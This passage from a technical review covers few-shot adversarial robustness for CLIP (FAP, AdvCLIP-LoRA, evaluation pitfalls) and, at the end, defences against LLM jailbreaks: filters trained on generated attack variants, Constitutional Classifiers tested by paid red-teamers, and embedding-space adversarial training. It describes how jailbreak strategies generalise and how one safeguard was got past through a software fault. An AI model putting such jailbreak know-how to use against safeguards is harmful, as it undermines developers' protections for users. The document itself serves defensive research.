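Depth matters because an attack passes through the whole image encoder. In one experiment with 16 images per class, prompts in the first two blocks gave a robust accuracy of 19.0%, and prompts in the first ten gave 58.0%. Clean accuracy rose much less, from 71.6% to 82.2%. Longer prompts helped only a little. (The paper says that this test used photographs of cars, but the figures match its results on flowers.)

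### Where FAP stops working

The consistency term has a useless solution, because a model that gives the same answer for every image never changes its answer under attack. Suppose there are two classes, and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.8 on a clean image and 0.4 on the attacked version. The natural loss is 0.22 and the KL term is 0.33. With $\lambda = 1.5$ and the similarity factor left out, the total is

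$$0.22 + 1.5 \times 0.33 \approx 0.73$$

A prompt that makes the model answer 50–50 on every image has a natural loss of 0.69 and a KL term of zero. The total loss is therefore 0.69, which can be low enough for training to select this prompt.

Zhou and colleagues saw this in unstable runs, where the robust loss fell to zero early and stayed close to it for much of training, while the natural loss remained high. The failure hurt results badly on pet images but only slightly on images of everyday objects. It mostly occurred at moderate values of $\lambda$, which the example doesn't explain.

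AdvMaPLe learns the text vectors and computes the image vectors from them, so the text prompt can make clean and attacked outputs equal. To fix this, FAP computes the text vectors from the image vectors. With FAP's loss, this change raised robust accuracy on trained classes from 35.26% to 39.15%. With TeCoA, it made almost no difference (30.66% before and 30.10% after). That fits the explanation, because TeCoA has no consistency term that could fall to zero.

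Increasing $\lambda$ makes the model more robust only up to a point. Raising $\lambda$ from 1.0 to 2.5 increased robust accuracy on trained classes from 36.31% to 41.38% but reduced clean accuracy from 71.95% to 68.44%. Above 2.5, both fell. At 3.5, clean accuracy on new classes was 41.57%, nearly 11 points lower than at 1.0.

The largest weakness is on classes that were not in the training set. Averaged over three runs, FAP's clean accuracy was 70.52% on trained classes and 49.58% on new ones, while its robust accuracy was 38.05% on trained classes and 21.86% on new ones. So about 54% of its correct answers survived the attack on trained classes, compared with 44% on new classes. If that share had stayed at 54%, robust accuracy on new classes would have been 26.8%. About 11 of the 16 points of robust accuracy lost therefore come from classifying fewer images from new classes correctly even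 without an attack, and about five come from weaker resistance to the attack.

FAP's loss function didn't clearly help with new classes either. FAP beat AdvVLP by 5.7 points on the classes used in training, but by only a quarter of a point on new classes, where AdvVLP reached 21.61%.

Training on a wide range of classes may help robustness transfer more than training on data close to the task. When Zhou and colleagues trained FAP on 16 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, its robust accuracy on other datasets averaged 25.06%. When they trained it on half of a dataset's classes and tested it on the other half, the average was 21.86%, even though each test had fewer classes to choose from. The two averages don't cover exactly the same datasets.

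### Adversarial training with low-rank updates

LoRA can change the weights throughout both encoders, so it might correct more of CLIP's weaknesses than prompts can. Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, combined rank-2 LoRA with adversarial training and reported much larger gains than FAP's. Their method, AdvCLIP-LoRA, repeats three steps:

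1. Take a batch of 16 or 32 images and add the current perturbation $\delta$.
2. Change $\delta$ to increase the average loss over the batch, and bring it back within the limit. This step can run $\tau$ times.
3. Update the LoRA matrices to lower the loss on the perturbed batch.

The table averages their results over eight datasets with CLIP ViT-B/16. The test attack is PGD with 20 steps.

| Images per class | Ordinary LoRA, clean | Ordinary LoRA, robust | $\tau = 1$, clean | $\tau = 1$, robust | $\tau = 6$, clean | $\tau = 6$, robust |
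|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.1% | 8.3% | 70.9% | 13.3% | 63.2% | 20.1% |
| 4 | 81.2% | 8.9% | 79.3% | 35.5% | 79.6% | 59.8% |
| 16 | 85.0% | 10.0% | 84.5% | 39.0% | 83.8% | 67.0% |

As with FAP, adversarial training with one image per class improved robust accuracy too little to justify the loss in clean accuracy. With 16 images per class, robust accuracy rose by 57 points and clean accuracy fell by only about one point. If that result is right, training on a few examples can make a model robust with a much smaller loss in clean accuracy than the other evidence suggests.

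There are several reasons to doubt it. As Ghiasvand and colleagues write the algorithm, all the images in a batch share one $\delta$. Ordinary adversarial training finds the worst change for each image separately:

$$\min_{A,B}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\delta L(x+\delta, y)\Big] \quad \text{becomes} \quad \min_{A,B}\; \max_\delta\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(x+\delta, y)\big]$$

The shared perturbation can never do more harm on average than perturbations chosen separately for each image. In the earlier two-input example, the worst perturbation for a $+1$ input lowered its score by 0.6. Applying the same perturbation to a $-1$ input also lowers its score by 0.6, which makes that input safer. With many classes, a shared perturbation can still do harm, for instance by pushing every image towards the same wrong class, but it can't be tailored to each image. This training is therefore unlikely to produce strong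 resistance to attacks designed for each image.

The test attack also seems weak. The paper gives its limit as $\epsilon = 2$ without a unit. If this means 2/255, the limit is twice FAP's. Yet ordinary LoRA on ViT-B/32, with no adversarial training, kept 47.80% accuracy on everyday objects under this attack, while unadapted CLIP of the same size kept 26.23% under FAP's smaller limit. Fine-tuning on clean images could explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

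The results also vary in ways that are hard to explain. With 16 images per class and $\tau = 10$, robust accuracy on ImageNet was 57.56% with ViT-B/16 but 17.93% with ViT-B/32, whereas the two backbones were less than two points apart for FAP. Ghiasvand and colleagues also tested FGSM, a one-step attack, with a limit of 10. On ViT-B/32 with $\tau = 10$, accuracy on food photographs under FGSM was 50.40% with four images per class, 16.25% with eight and 48.62% with 16. The drop at eight images seems more likely to come from a difference in test settings than from the number of images.

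Ghiasvand and colleagues also prove that their algorithm reaches a point where the worst-case training loss has almost no slope. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly concave in $\delta$, meaning that it curves downwards around a single peak. Deep networks generally don't meet this assumption, and the proof doesn't cover test images. In the experiments, they instead kept the model with the highest accuracy on a validation set. This choice may matter a lot for robust overfitting, because the number of training steps grows with the number of images per class. On a task with 100 classes and 16 images per class, their formula gives 8,000 steps, or 160 passes through the data, compared with ten passes for FAP.

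The paper's comparison with FAP doesn't show which method is better. Ghiasvand and colleagues took the results for FAP and other adversarial prompt methods from a separate 2025 paper, and their argument in this comparison is based on clean accuracy. Comparing robustness would require running both methods on the same images and attacking each test image separately, with the same perturbation limit.

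### Whether the backbone must already be robust

FAP and AdvCLIP-LoRA both start from standard CLIP, but Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* that a robust pretrained model is necessary. They report that parameter-efficient methods starting from a standard model either fail to become robust or remain much less robust on the new task, even with adversarial training during adaptation. When the pretrained model was robust, a linear classifier on its fixed features did better on certain datasets than full fine-tuning and other parameter-efficient methods that started from a random classifier.

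A simple bound shows why the backbone matters so much for a linear classifier. Suppose an attack can move an image's feature vector by a distance of at most $r$, and let $w_y$ and $w_k$ be the classifier's weights for the correct class and for some other class $k$. The correct class's lead over $k$ can then shrink by at most

$$\|w_y - w_k\| \, r$$

If the weights differ by a vector of length 1 and the lead is 0.4, an attack cannot change the prediction when $r$ is below 0.4. Training the classifier can change the weights and the lead, but $r$ depends entirely on the backbone. Adversarial pretraining can make $r$ small using millions of images. LoRA and visual prompts can also reduce it, but they must be trained on the few images of the new task.

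The bound also helps explain how a linear classifier could beat full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a few images can increase $r$ again, but training a classifier on fixed features does not change it. Hua and colleagues found that training only the classifier preserved the robustness from pretraining especially well. They therefore propose training the classifier adversarially on fixed features, then initializing adversarial fine-tuning with its weights. Kumar and colleagues also recommended training the classifier before fine-tuning, to protect accuracy under natural shift.

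FAP's prompts raised robust accuracy from about 4% to 35% on a standard backbone, which contradicts the claim that parameter-efficient adversarial training always fails there. The results are still consistent with the weaker claim that robustness remains poor, because nearly half of the model's correct answers changed when an attacker could move each pixel value by one brightness level.

FAP's results on transfer from ImageNet suggest a limit that more data doesn't remove. AdvVP with all of ImageNet, FAP with 16 images per class and FAP with 32 images per class all reached about 25% on other datasets. The 32-image run also used deeper prompts, but gained only a third of a point. The cause could be the standard backbone or the small number of trainable parameters, and these runs don't show which. On a task's own classes, more images still helped, and FAP gained five points between eight and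 16 images per class.

AdvCLIP-LoRA is weak evidence for now because of the doubts about its attack. If its 67% robust accuracy with a standard backbone holds up, it would be a much stronger counterexample, because there would be little need for a robust backbone. Kumano's theorem on adversarial pretraining also supports Hua's position. A direct test would train FAP's prompts on standard CLIP and on an adversarially fine-tuned CLIP of the same size, using the same few images and the same attack. It should also include a linear classifier on the robust features, which takes little compute to train and which Zhou and colleagues did not compare with FAP.

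A robust backbone has drawbacks. Someone has to train it on a large dataset, although many developers can then share it. It may also perform worse under natural shift, as Jia and colleagues found on ImageNet-A. A developer who expects unusual images more often than attacks could end up with a less reliable model.

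## Whether the reported robustness survives stricter testing

Robust accuracies such as FAP's 35% and AdvCLIP-LoRA's 67% are upper limits, because a better attack might have changed some of the correct answers that the test's attack left unchanged.

### How an attack can miss errors

The simplest mistake is to stop the attack too early. In the worked example with two inputs, an evaluator who took only one PGD step would have counted the input as robust, although a second step made the answer wrong.

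PGD also depends on the gradient pointing towards an error. If a model rounds its inputs, adds randomness or is so confident that its loss is almost flat, the gradient can be useless even though inputs that fool the model still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking or obfuscated gradients. Two warning signs are a single-step attack that does more damage than a multi-step one, and a gradient-free attack that does more damage than one with full access to the model.

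*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One raises the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss based on differences between class scores, which still gives a usable gradient when the cross-entropy is nearly flat. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the input that changes the model's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes to square regions of the image and keeps those that help the attack, without using gradients.

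AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as correct only if it survives all of them. It has no settings to choose, so evaluators can't weaken it by choosing bad ones. Other attacks can still find failures that it misses. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes how RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists each defence's AutoAttack score next to its best known accuracy.

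### Attacks that left out the prompt

In *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers*, Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024) combined standard adversarial training with prompt tuning of a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and found that almost all of the apparent robustness was false. This wasn't a few-shot experiment, but the few-shot methods tune the same kind of prompt.

The mistake is easy to make. Call the frozen backbone $f(x)$ and the model with its learned prompt $f(\theta_p, x)$. The ordinary attack followed the gradient of the backbone alone, while users would run the model with the prompt. The corrected attack follows the gradient of the complete model:

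$$\nabla_x L(f(x), y) \quad \text{becomes} \quad \nabla_x L(f(\theta_p, x), y)$$

The table shows accuracy before and after the correction. TRADES is the method whose loss FAP adapted.

| Training | Clean | One step, prompt left out | Ten steps, prompt left out | Ten steps, prompt included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, prompt at the input | 93.21% | 78.92% | 87.62% | 1.15% |
| PGD training, prompts in every layer | 94.84% | 82.49% | 90.30% | 3.04% |
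| TRADES, prompt at the input | 89.79% | 79.65% | 84.87% | 1.01% |
| TRADES, prompts in every layer | 92.64% | 85.93% | 89.65% | 3.17% |

Both warning signs appeared. In every row of the table, a one-step attack lowered accuracy more than a ten-step attack did. RayS, an attack that queries the model without using gradients, reduced the accuracy of the PGD-trained model with prompts in every layer to 5.06%.

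Eskandar and colleagues call this gradient obfuscation, but the complete model's gradients were effective for attacks, and ten steps along them cut accuracy to between 1% and 3%. The attacker had been using a different model's gradients. The training had the same flaw, so the prompts learned to handle images designed to fool a model that nobody would deploy.

Their own method, ADAPT, includes the prompt in the training attack. It kept about 38% to 40% accuracy under the corrected ten-step attack, the figure in the abstract, but only 18% to 20% under AutoAttack. Accuracy also fell for full fine-tuning with PGD training, from 53.41% to 34.77%, so the drop isn't specific to prompts. Several of the weaker defences kept more accuracy under AutoAttack than under a simpler attack (4.2% against 1.85% for TRADES with prompts in every layer), so it makes sense to run several attacks and count an image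 as robust only if all of them fail.

### FAP under stronger attacks

FAP's test attack includes the learned prompts, so FAP avoids this mistake. In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues also tested FAP with what they call Auto-Attack, but used only the two PGD versions. They argue that adversarial prompt tuning doesn't rely on obfuscated gradients. Square Attack would have been a good way to check that claim.

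Even two of the four attacks lowered robust accuracy substantially. On ImageNet, after training with 16 images per class, FAP's robust accuracy fell from 22.90% under 100-step PGD to 13.95% under the stronger attack, AdvMaPLe's from 21.90% to 13.01%, and AdvVLP's from 22.10% to 12.99%. About 40% of the images classified correctly under PGD were misclassified under the stronger attack.

The step size may explain part of this. Zhou and colleagues' training attack changes each pixel value by 1/255 per step, which is also the most it may change in total. Starting from the original image, the attack can therefore only leave a value unchanged or move it one level up or down. If the 100-step test used the same step size, it searched much more coarsely than the number of steps suggests. However, an ordinary image file can't store fractions of a brightness level, so an attacker who has to upload one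 might not get the full benefit of smaller steps.

The next table gives robust accuracy under the stronger attack at three limits. The models trained on 16 images per ImageNet class, and the averages cover ImageNet and ten other datasets.

| Method | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvVP | 12.52% | 5.46% | 1.99% |
| AdvVLP | 16.98% | 13.95% | 9.43% |
| AdvMaPLe | 17.40% | 14.27% | 9.56% |
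| FAP | 17.41% | 14.45% | 10.23% |
| AdvVLP's prompts with FAP's loss | 17.77% | 15.07% | 10.71% |

FAP and AdvMaPLe were practically tied at 1/255. At 4/255, a common limit for ImageNet, FAP still classified 48.27% of everyday objects correctly, but it averaged only 6.4% accuracy on the other ten datasets.

The last row's small lead at 1/255 comes from satellite images, where that version scored 12.70% and FAP scored 1.17%. A model that always gave the same answer would score about 10% on these images, so 12.70% may not reflect much real recognition.

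These results also cast doubt on FAP's best-known claim, that with 16 images per class it matches AdvVP trained on all of ImageNet, at about 25% accuracy under 100-step PGD. Under the stronger attack, FAP fell to 17.41%, while the 16-image version of AdvVP fell only from 12.97% to 12.52%. The averages may not cover exactly the same datasets. Still, if the full version of AdvVP lost as little accuracy as the 16-image version, it would be clearly more robust than FAP. Confirming this would require rerunning the comparison under the stronger attack.

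Changing the network mattered less. With ViT-B/16, FAP averaged about 23% on other datasets under 100-step PGD, slightly less than with ViT-B/32.

### The cost on other tasks and other kinds of change

Training with FAP on ImageNet lowered average clean accuracy over the same 11 datasets from 61.91% to 47.76%. Accuracy fell from 80.50% to 55.83% on food and from 60.40% to 38.70% on cars, but only from 91.50% to 87.80% on everyday objects. AdvVLP and AdvMaPLe reduced clean accuracy by about as much as FAP.

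A rough calculation shows when the trade is worth making. FAP loses about 14 points on clean images. Under the stronger attack it gains between 13 and 17 points, depending on whether unadapted CLIP keeps the 4.26% it had under PGD or falls to zero. If a share $q$ of the inputs are attacks, FAP gives more correct answers overall only when

$$q > \frac{14.15}{14.15 + g}, \qquad 13.15 \le g \le 17.41$$

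so attackers would have to supply roughly half of all inputs (45% to 52%). A mistake under attack may of course cost far more than an ordinary one, which would lower the threshold. The calculation also applies only to tasks outside the training set. On the classes it trained on, FAP with 16 images per class slightly improved clean accuracy, and there is no such trade-off.

FAP's tests always limit how far each pixel value can move, so they don't cover a sticker on a road sign, a rotated photograph or fog. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, tested some changes of this kind, though with a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet. Adversarial training with a limit of 0.03, or about 8/255, reduced the error under attack from 94.06% to 70.32%, but raised the average error on 15 kinds of corruption from 58.06% to 71.41%. Error on unaltered images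 also rose by 11 points, so most of the increase on corrupted images probably came from the model becoming worse at recognising images in general.

### Classes that the average hides

Amerehi and Healy also measured how much the error varied between classes. On clean images, the average error rose from 20.87% to about 32%, and the standard deviation across classes rose from 15.65 to 17.78 percentage points.

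Under attack, the ordinary network did badly on nearly every class, and the standard deviation of accuracy across classes was only 4.71 points. After adversarial training, the standard deviation was 15.77 points. Average robust accuracy was about 30%, but a class one standard deviation below the average had about 14% and a class one standard deviation above had about 45%. A developer who needs protection for a particular class can't rely on the average. With 16 training images per class, the differences between classes could be larger, since a class with unrepresentative images has few others to compensate.

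Amerehi and Healy propose adding labels that record how each training image was altered. This reduced the clean error to 26.70% and, apparently, the error under attack to 32.70%. The second figure needs an independent check because it implies a robust accuracy of 67% at about 8/255, whereas the best checkpoint that Rice and colleagues found on ImageNet had 37.3% at half that limit. The attack may well have been weak. The test used only 40-step PGD, and even the undefended network kept almost 6% accuracy under it, whereas CLIP fell to 0.00% at 4/255.

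### Three draws are too few

A few-shot result depends on which images the researcher samples. Across runs, the standard deviation of FAP's average clean accuracy was 7.44 points with one image per class and 0.08 with 16. On individual datasets, the standard deviation could exceed the score. With four images per class, FAP's robust accuracy on pets was 9.30% with a standard deviation of 12.30 points, which two runs near zero and one near 27% would produce.

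Another result on pets shows how a reported gain can disappear into this variation. After training on half of the breeds with 16 images each, FAP had a robust accuracy of 34.13% on those breeds and AdvVLP had 31.80%, so FAP seems to lead by 2.33 points. The standard deviations over three runs were 8.01 and 18.82. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is therefore about

$$\sqrt{\frac{8.01^2 + 18.82^2}{2}} \approx 14.5$$

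The divisor is two, one less than the number of runs, because the deviations appear to be measured from the average of the same three runs. The uncertainty is six times the gain.

The published figures suggest that one of AdvVLP's three runs failed by naming the same breed for every image. If two runs reached an accuracy of $a$ and the failed run had an accuracy of $b$, the average is $(2a+b)/3$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}\,(a-b)/3$. Solving these for robust accuracy gives $a = 45.1\%$ and $b = 5.2\%$. Solving them for clean accuracy, which averaged 60.67% with a standard deviation of 39.22, gives $a = 88.4\%$ and again $b = 5.2\%$. With 19 breeds (half of the 37, rounded up), a model that always names the same breed would be right about 5.3% of the time, with or without an attack.

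So AdvVLP almost certainly failed completely in one run and beat FAP's average by 11 points in the other two. Leaving out the failure would be unfair to FAP, because reliability is one of its advantages. But a developer would notice a model that always gives the same answer and could restart training with another random seed. Whether FAP is better on this dataset depends on whether the comparison allows such restarts.

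On classes outside the training set, FAP's average lead over AdvVLP across the 11 datasets was 0.25 points. Combining the standard deviations for the individual datasets, and treating the datasets as independent, gives this lead a standard error of about 1.6 points. The paper prints 2.57 and 3.86 beside the two averages, but these are means of the 11 standard deviations and can't be used directly. Other gains are more secure, such as FAP's 1.63-point lead over AdvMaPLe when training and testing used the same classes, with 16 training images per class. The averages in that comparison varied by only 0.28 and 0.56 points between runs.

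Zhou and colleagues saw training succeed on one small sample and fail on another, which suggests that it matters which examples are drawn. Their three runs don't separate this effect from that of the random starting prompt. Repeating the training on each sample with several starting prompts would separate the two.

### Settings chosen with labels that users don't have

Like Singh, Wang and their colleagues, researchers often choose settings using far more labelled images than the method trains on. *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models* (Silva-Rodríguez, Hajimiri and colleagues, 2023) tested how much several popular CLIP methods depend on this by finding the best settings for one dataset, using its whole test set, and then applying them to another. In the worst case, a method did 21% worse than a linear classifier that started from CLIP's text vectors.

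They then compared methods using one fixed configuration for all datasets and no validation images. With one image per class and a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, CLIP-Adapter averaged 58.43% clean accuracy, less than a point above zero-shot CLIP. The linear classifier averaged 61.28%. Without cropping, zooming and flipping, it would have averaged 57.72%, no better than zero-shot CLIP, so simple augmentation helped. With four images per class, the gain from augmentation was still 2.57 points.

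Under natural shift, the lack of validation images did more damage. These results are for ViT-B/16 with 16 ImageNet images per class.

| Method, no validation images | ImageNet | Average under natural shift |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.71% | 57.17% |
| Tip-Adapter, trained version | 51.71% | 35.58% |
| CLIP-Adapter | 68.46% | 50.72% |
| Linear classifier from text vectors | 69.73% | 53.65% |
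| CLAP | 73.38% | 60.04% |

Wang and colleagues' linear classifier, which also started from text vectors but had a validation set, scored 73.74% and 60.29%. The two studies differ in other ways, but much of the gap probably comes from tuning and from when training stopped. A method that looks safe under natural shift in a paper can still do worse than zero-shot CLIP for someone with only 16 images per class.

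CLAP, the method that Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues propose, gets most of this back without extra labels. It adds a penalty for moving each class's weights $w_c$ away from its text vector $t_c$:

$$L = \text{cross-entropy} + \sum_c \lambda_c \, \|t_c - w_c\|^2$$

The strength $\lambda_c$ is the average probability that unadapted CLIP gives to class $c$ on that class's training images. If CLIP already recognises a class, the weights for that class stay close to the text vector; otherwise they can move further.

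Setting aside labelled images for validation can be worthwhile when more labels are available. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues gave every method the same total number of labels, so methods without validation could train on all of them. With one training and one validation image per class, the best tuned method scored 64.7%, compared with 66.1% for CLAP, which trained on both images. With 16 training and four validation images per class, the tuned method scored 77.1% and CLAP scored 75.1%.

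Selecting a model on a very small validation set can do harm. In a CLIP experiment on CIFAR-10, *The Sample Complexity of Parameter-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) compared 577 candidates, including the zero-shot model. With 32 validation shots or fewer, the candidate with the lowest validation loss performed worse than zero-shot CLIP. Among so many candidates, some will have a low validation loss by chance. Penalising candidates for their distance from the zero-shot weights fixed the problem, and with 64 shots or more the two selection methods gave almost identical results.

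Later audits still find this problem. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) reports that the best settings vary by task and that few-shot results are sensitive to them. *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied classifiers that take a weighted average of each class's text vector and its mean image features. Even with the mixing ratio chosen on the test set, these classifiers were on average 1.9 points less accurate than CLAP, which used no validation images. So a tuned method isn't necessarily better than a simple one that needs no tuning. *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025) takes a cautious approach. It lets rival methods that need validation use the in-distribution test set and labels their results upper bounds.

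These audits measured clean accuracy or accuracy under natural shift. Adversarial training probably depends even more on tuning, because robust overfitting makes the stopping point important and each method also has a setting for the weight of the attack.

### What a convincing test would contain

The attack should go through the complete model, including any prompts or adapters, and search for a separate change to each image. An evaluator would run all four parts of AutoAttack plus at least one attack designed for the method under test, and count an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. Raising the limit on the size of these changes helps check the attack, which is broken if accuracy never falls to chance or below. Testing 1,000 images keeps the computation manageable, with a standard error of at most about 1.6 percentage points.

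The label budget should include every labelled image that influences the model, so "16 images per class" would cover both training and validation. Ten or more draws of these images would be much better than three. Every method should use the same draws, so an unlucky sample affects them all. The paper should report the result of each run as well as the average, how many runs failed, and whether a developer could have detected the failures from the training images.

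Evaluations should report robust accuracy alongside clean accuracy, accuracy under corruptions and natural distribution shift, accuracy on the worst classes, and performance on other tasks. They should also include two baselines that need little compute: zero-shot CLIP and a linear classifier on an adversarially trained backbone. FAP's appendices already cover much of this, with results for several perturbation limits, two networks and every dataset. The most useful additions would be the two missing attacks, more few-shot draws and the linear classifier baseline.

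## Teaching language models to resist new attacks from a few examples

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a harmful request that its developer trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks come in families, because a trick that works once usually works with other wording and for other harmful requests. The few-shot problem is to block a whole family after seeing one or a few of its members. The developer can retrain the model or add a filter that screens prompts before they reach it.

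Studies of jailbreaks usually report the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get a harmful answer. Jailbreaks have no size limit like the 4/255 used for attacks on images, because an attacker can type anything. A low success rate therefore applies only to the kinds of attack tested. It also means little without the rate of wrongful refusals, because a model that refuses every request would have an attack success rate of zero.

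### One observed attack and a thousand variants

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a developer can block six published jailbreak strategies after seeing only a few successful examples of each. Their best method fine-tunes a filter in four steps:

1. Take one successful attack from each strategy. (They also tried larger numbers, up to 25.)
2. Give the attack to Llama-3.1-70B, a general-purpose language model, along with a different harmful request. The model summarises the strategy and then writes a new prompt that applies it to the new request. This step runs 1,000 times per strategy.
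3. Mix the resulting 5,000 to 6,000 attacks with an equal number of harmless prompts from real users, and fine-tune Llama Guard 2, an existing filter with 8 billion parameters, on the mixture. The training uses LoRA and goes through the data once.
4. Set the filter's threshold so that the system refuses as many prompts in the training data as it did before.

With one training example per strategy, the filter cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on new attacks of the observed kinds and 93.6% on variants it had not seen, across three protected models, including GPT-4o. After training, the average success rate over both test sets was about 1.3%. If both sets started from the same rate, roughly 38% of attacks worked before training, and about 0.2% of the observed kinds and 2.4% of the unseen variants worked afterwards.

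Peng and colleagues call the unseen variants out-of-distribution, but each one modifies a strategy the filter had already seen an example of, for instance by using a different encoding or a longer prompt. The result shows that a filter can generalise within a family of attacks, but not that it can recognise a new family.

Training the filter on the observed attacks alone lowered the average attack success rate to 12%, and training it with 1,000 generated variants per strategy lowered it to 1.3%. Extra training steps can't explain the difference, because Peng and colleagues repeated the observed attacks in the 12% run until the training set was the same size. In Piedboeuf and Langlais's experiments, by contrast, plain copies of the training sentences worked about as well as edited ones.

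The size of the generator mattered less than the number of variants. The generators ranged from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Using the strongest instead of the weakest lowered the attack success rate by about 40%, but the improvement was not steady.

The other four defences benefited less from the generated variants. One had a language model write text patterns to match against prompts. With one example per strategy, it cut the success rate of the observed attacks more than 15-fold, but it did much worse on unseen variants. A simple classifier on sentence vectors also generalised poorly. Adding generated variants roughly halved the attack success rate against both defences. A defence that adds a reminder to the user's prompt worked better than the fine-tuned filter when neither had generated variants, but adding them barely improved it.

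All five defences increased refusals of harmless prompts, and the fine-tuned filter increased them least. This may be partly because its harmless training prompts came from WildChat, as did the harmless test prompts. WildChat had also been screened for inappropriate content, so the test included few of the borderline questions that a filter is most likely to block by mistake.

### What the generator knows

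A language model can separate a jailbreak's strategy from its particular request and combine that strategy with many other requests. Unlike a random crop of a photograph, these rewrites can add much that the original lacked, because the model has learned from a vast amount of text how the same idea can appear in different words, formats and topics. A filter trained on the rewrites can then learn what these attacks have in common, which it couldn't learn from a single example.

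The labels are also easier to get right than in most few-shot tasks, because a generated jailbreak only has to count as an attack, while a generated picture of a bird has to match one of many similar species. Even so, some of the generated prompts kept the style of the attack but lost the harmful request, so the filter trained on harmless text labelled as an attack. With thousands of harmless examples in the training set, these mistakes evidently did little damage.

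Prior exposure may also have helped the generator. At least two of the six strategies were public in 2023, before the release of Llama-3.1, so its training data may have included discussions of them. A strategy that nobody has written about could be harder to imitate.

Part of the gain may also come from the filter learning to recognise harmful topics rather than strategies, since the variants covered many more topics than the observed attacks did. To separate the two effects, someone could train the same filter on 1,000 plainly worded harmful requests and compare it with one trained on the variants.

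### Filters trained from written rules

A developer can also generate attacks before observing any. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a written list of what a model may discuss, such as the properties of household chemicals, and what it may not, such as how to acquire restricted chemicals. A language model writes requests and answers for every category. The researchers then translate and paraphrase these or apply known jailbreak techniques to them, and use the resulting data to train two filters, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. The output filter updates its estimate of harm as each word appears, so it can stop an answer partway through.

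A filter can also be trained on data generated from rules and descriptions of known techniques instead of observed examples. This isn't few-shot learning from attacks, but it shows how far generated data can go when people try to defeat the filter. Sharma and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one approach that works on nearly every question in a domain. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the attempt. Nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, although some extracted harmful information. One apparent success relied on a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending text after the filter had flagged it.

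The prototype refused far too many harmless requests for everyday use. A later version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts held out from training, compared with 14% without filters. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed for each answer by 23.7%. This version was tested with automated attacks, whereas the 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the prototype. A successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), runs its more compute-intensive filter only on conversations that a lighter one has flagged, and reports fewer refusals of harmless requests than earlier work.

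### Adversarial training on internal representations

Standard adversarial training takes a lot of computation for language models because text is discrete. An attacker can't change a word slightly, the way they could brighten a pixel, so they have to search through combinations of tokens (words or parts of words). With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ ways to add 20 tokens to a prompt. R2D2, an earlier method, searched for attacks of this kind during training and needed 2,570 passes through the model each time it updated an attack.

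Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, avoid the search by attacking the numbers that represent the text. A language model first converts each token $v_i$ into a vector $E(v_i)$, called its embedding. The attack adds a small change to every one:

$$E(v_1)+\delta_1,\; \dots,\; E(v_n)+\delta_n, \qquad \|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon$$

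The altered vectors needn't correspond to any real text. Because they can change smoothly, ten gradient steps, much like those of PGD, are enough to find an effective attack. The attack makes a particular harmful answer more likely, and training then changes the model to lower

$$-\log p(\text{refusal} \mid x+\delta) \;+\; \log p(\text{harmful answer} \mid x+\delta) \;-\; \log p(\text{good answer} \mid x')$$

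where $x$ is a harmful request and $x'$ a harmless one. The last term is there to keep the model useful.

With this method, called CAT, each attack takes 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2. Training as a whole took about 700 times fewer passes with CAT than with R2D2, and about 300 times fewer with a variant called CAPO. Instead of training on harmless requests, CAPO uses a loss that penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

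The table shows results for two of the models. GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR automatically search for text that jailbreaks a model, so they test whether robustness to altered vectors carries over to attacks that use real text. MT-Bench rates the quality of answers out of 10. "Answered" is the share of 40 simple harmless requests that the model didn't refuse.

| Model | MT-Bench | Answered | GCG success | AutoDAN success | PAIR success |
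|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 8.14 | 97.5% | 25% | 12.5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 7.39 | 65% | 5% | 2.5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 7.53 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.74 | 100% | 87.5% | 65% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 5.81 | 100% | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% |

Robustness to altered vectors carried over to real text, but unevenly. CAT barely helped against PAIR, which uses a second language model to reword the request. CAPO on Phi-3-Mini stopped all three attacks, and the paper bases its claim of 100% robustness on this result. However, another attack that fills the prompt with examples still succeeded 17.5% of the time. Each test used only 40 harmful requests, so a single answer changes the result by 2.5 percentage points.

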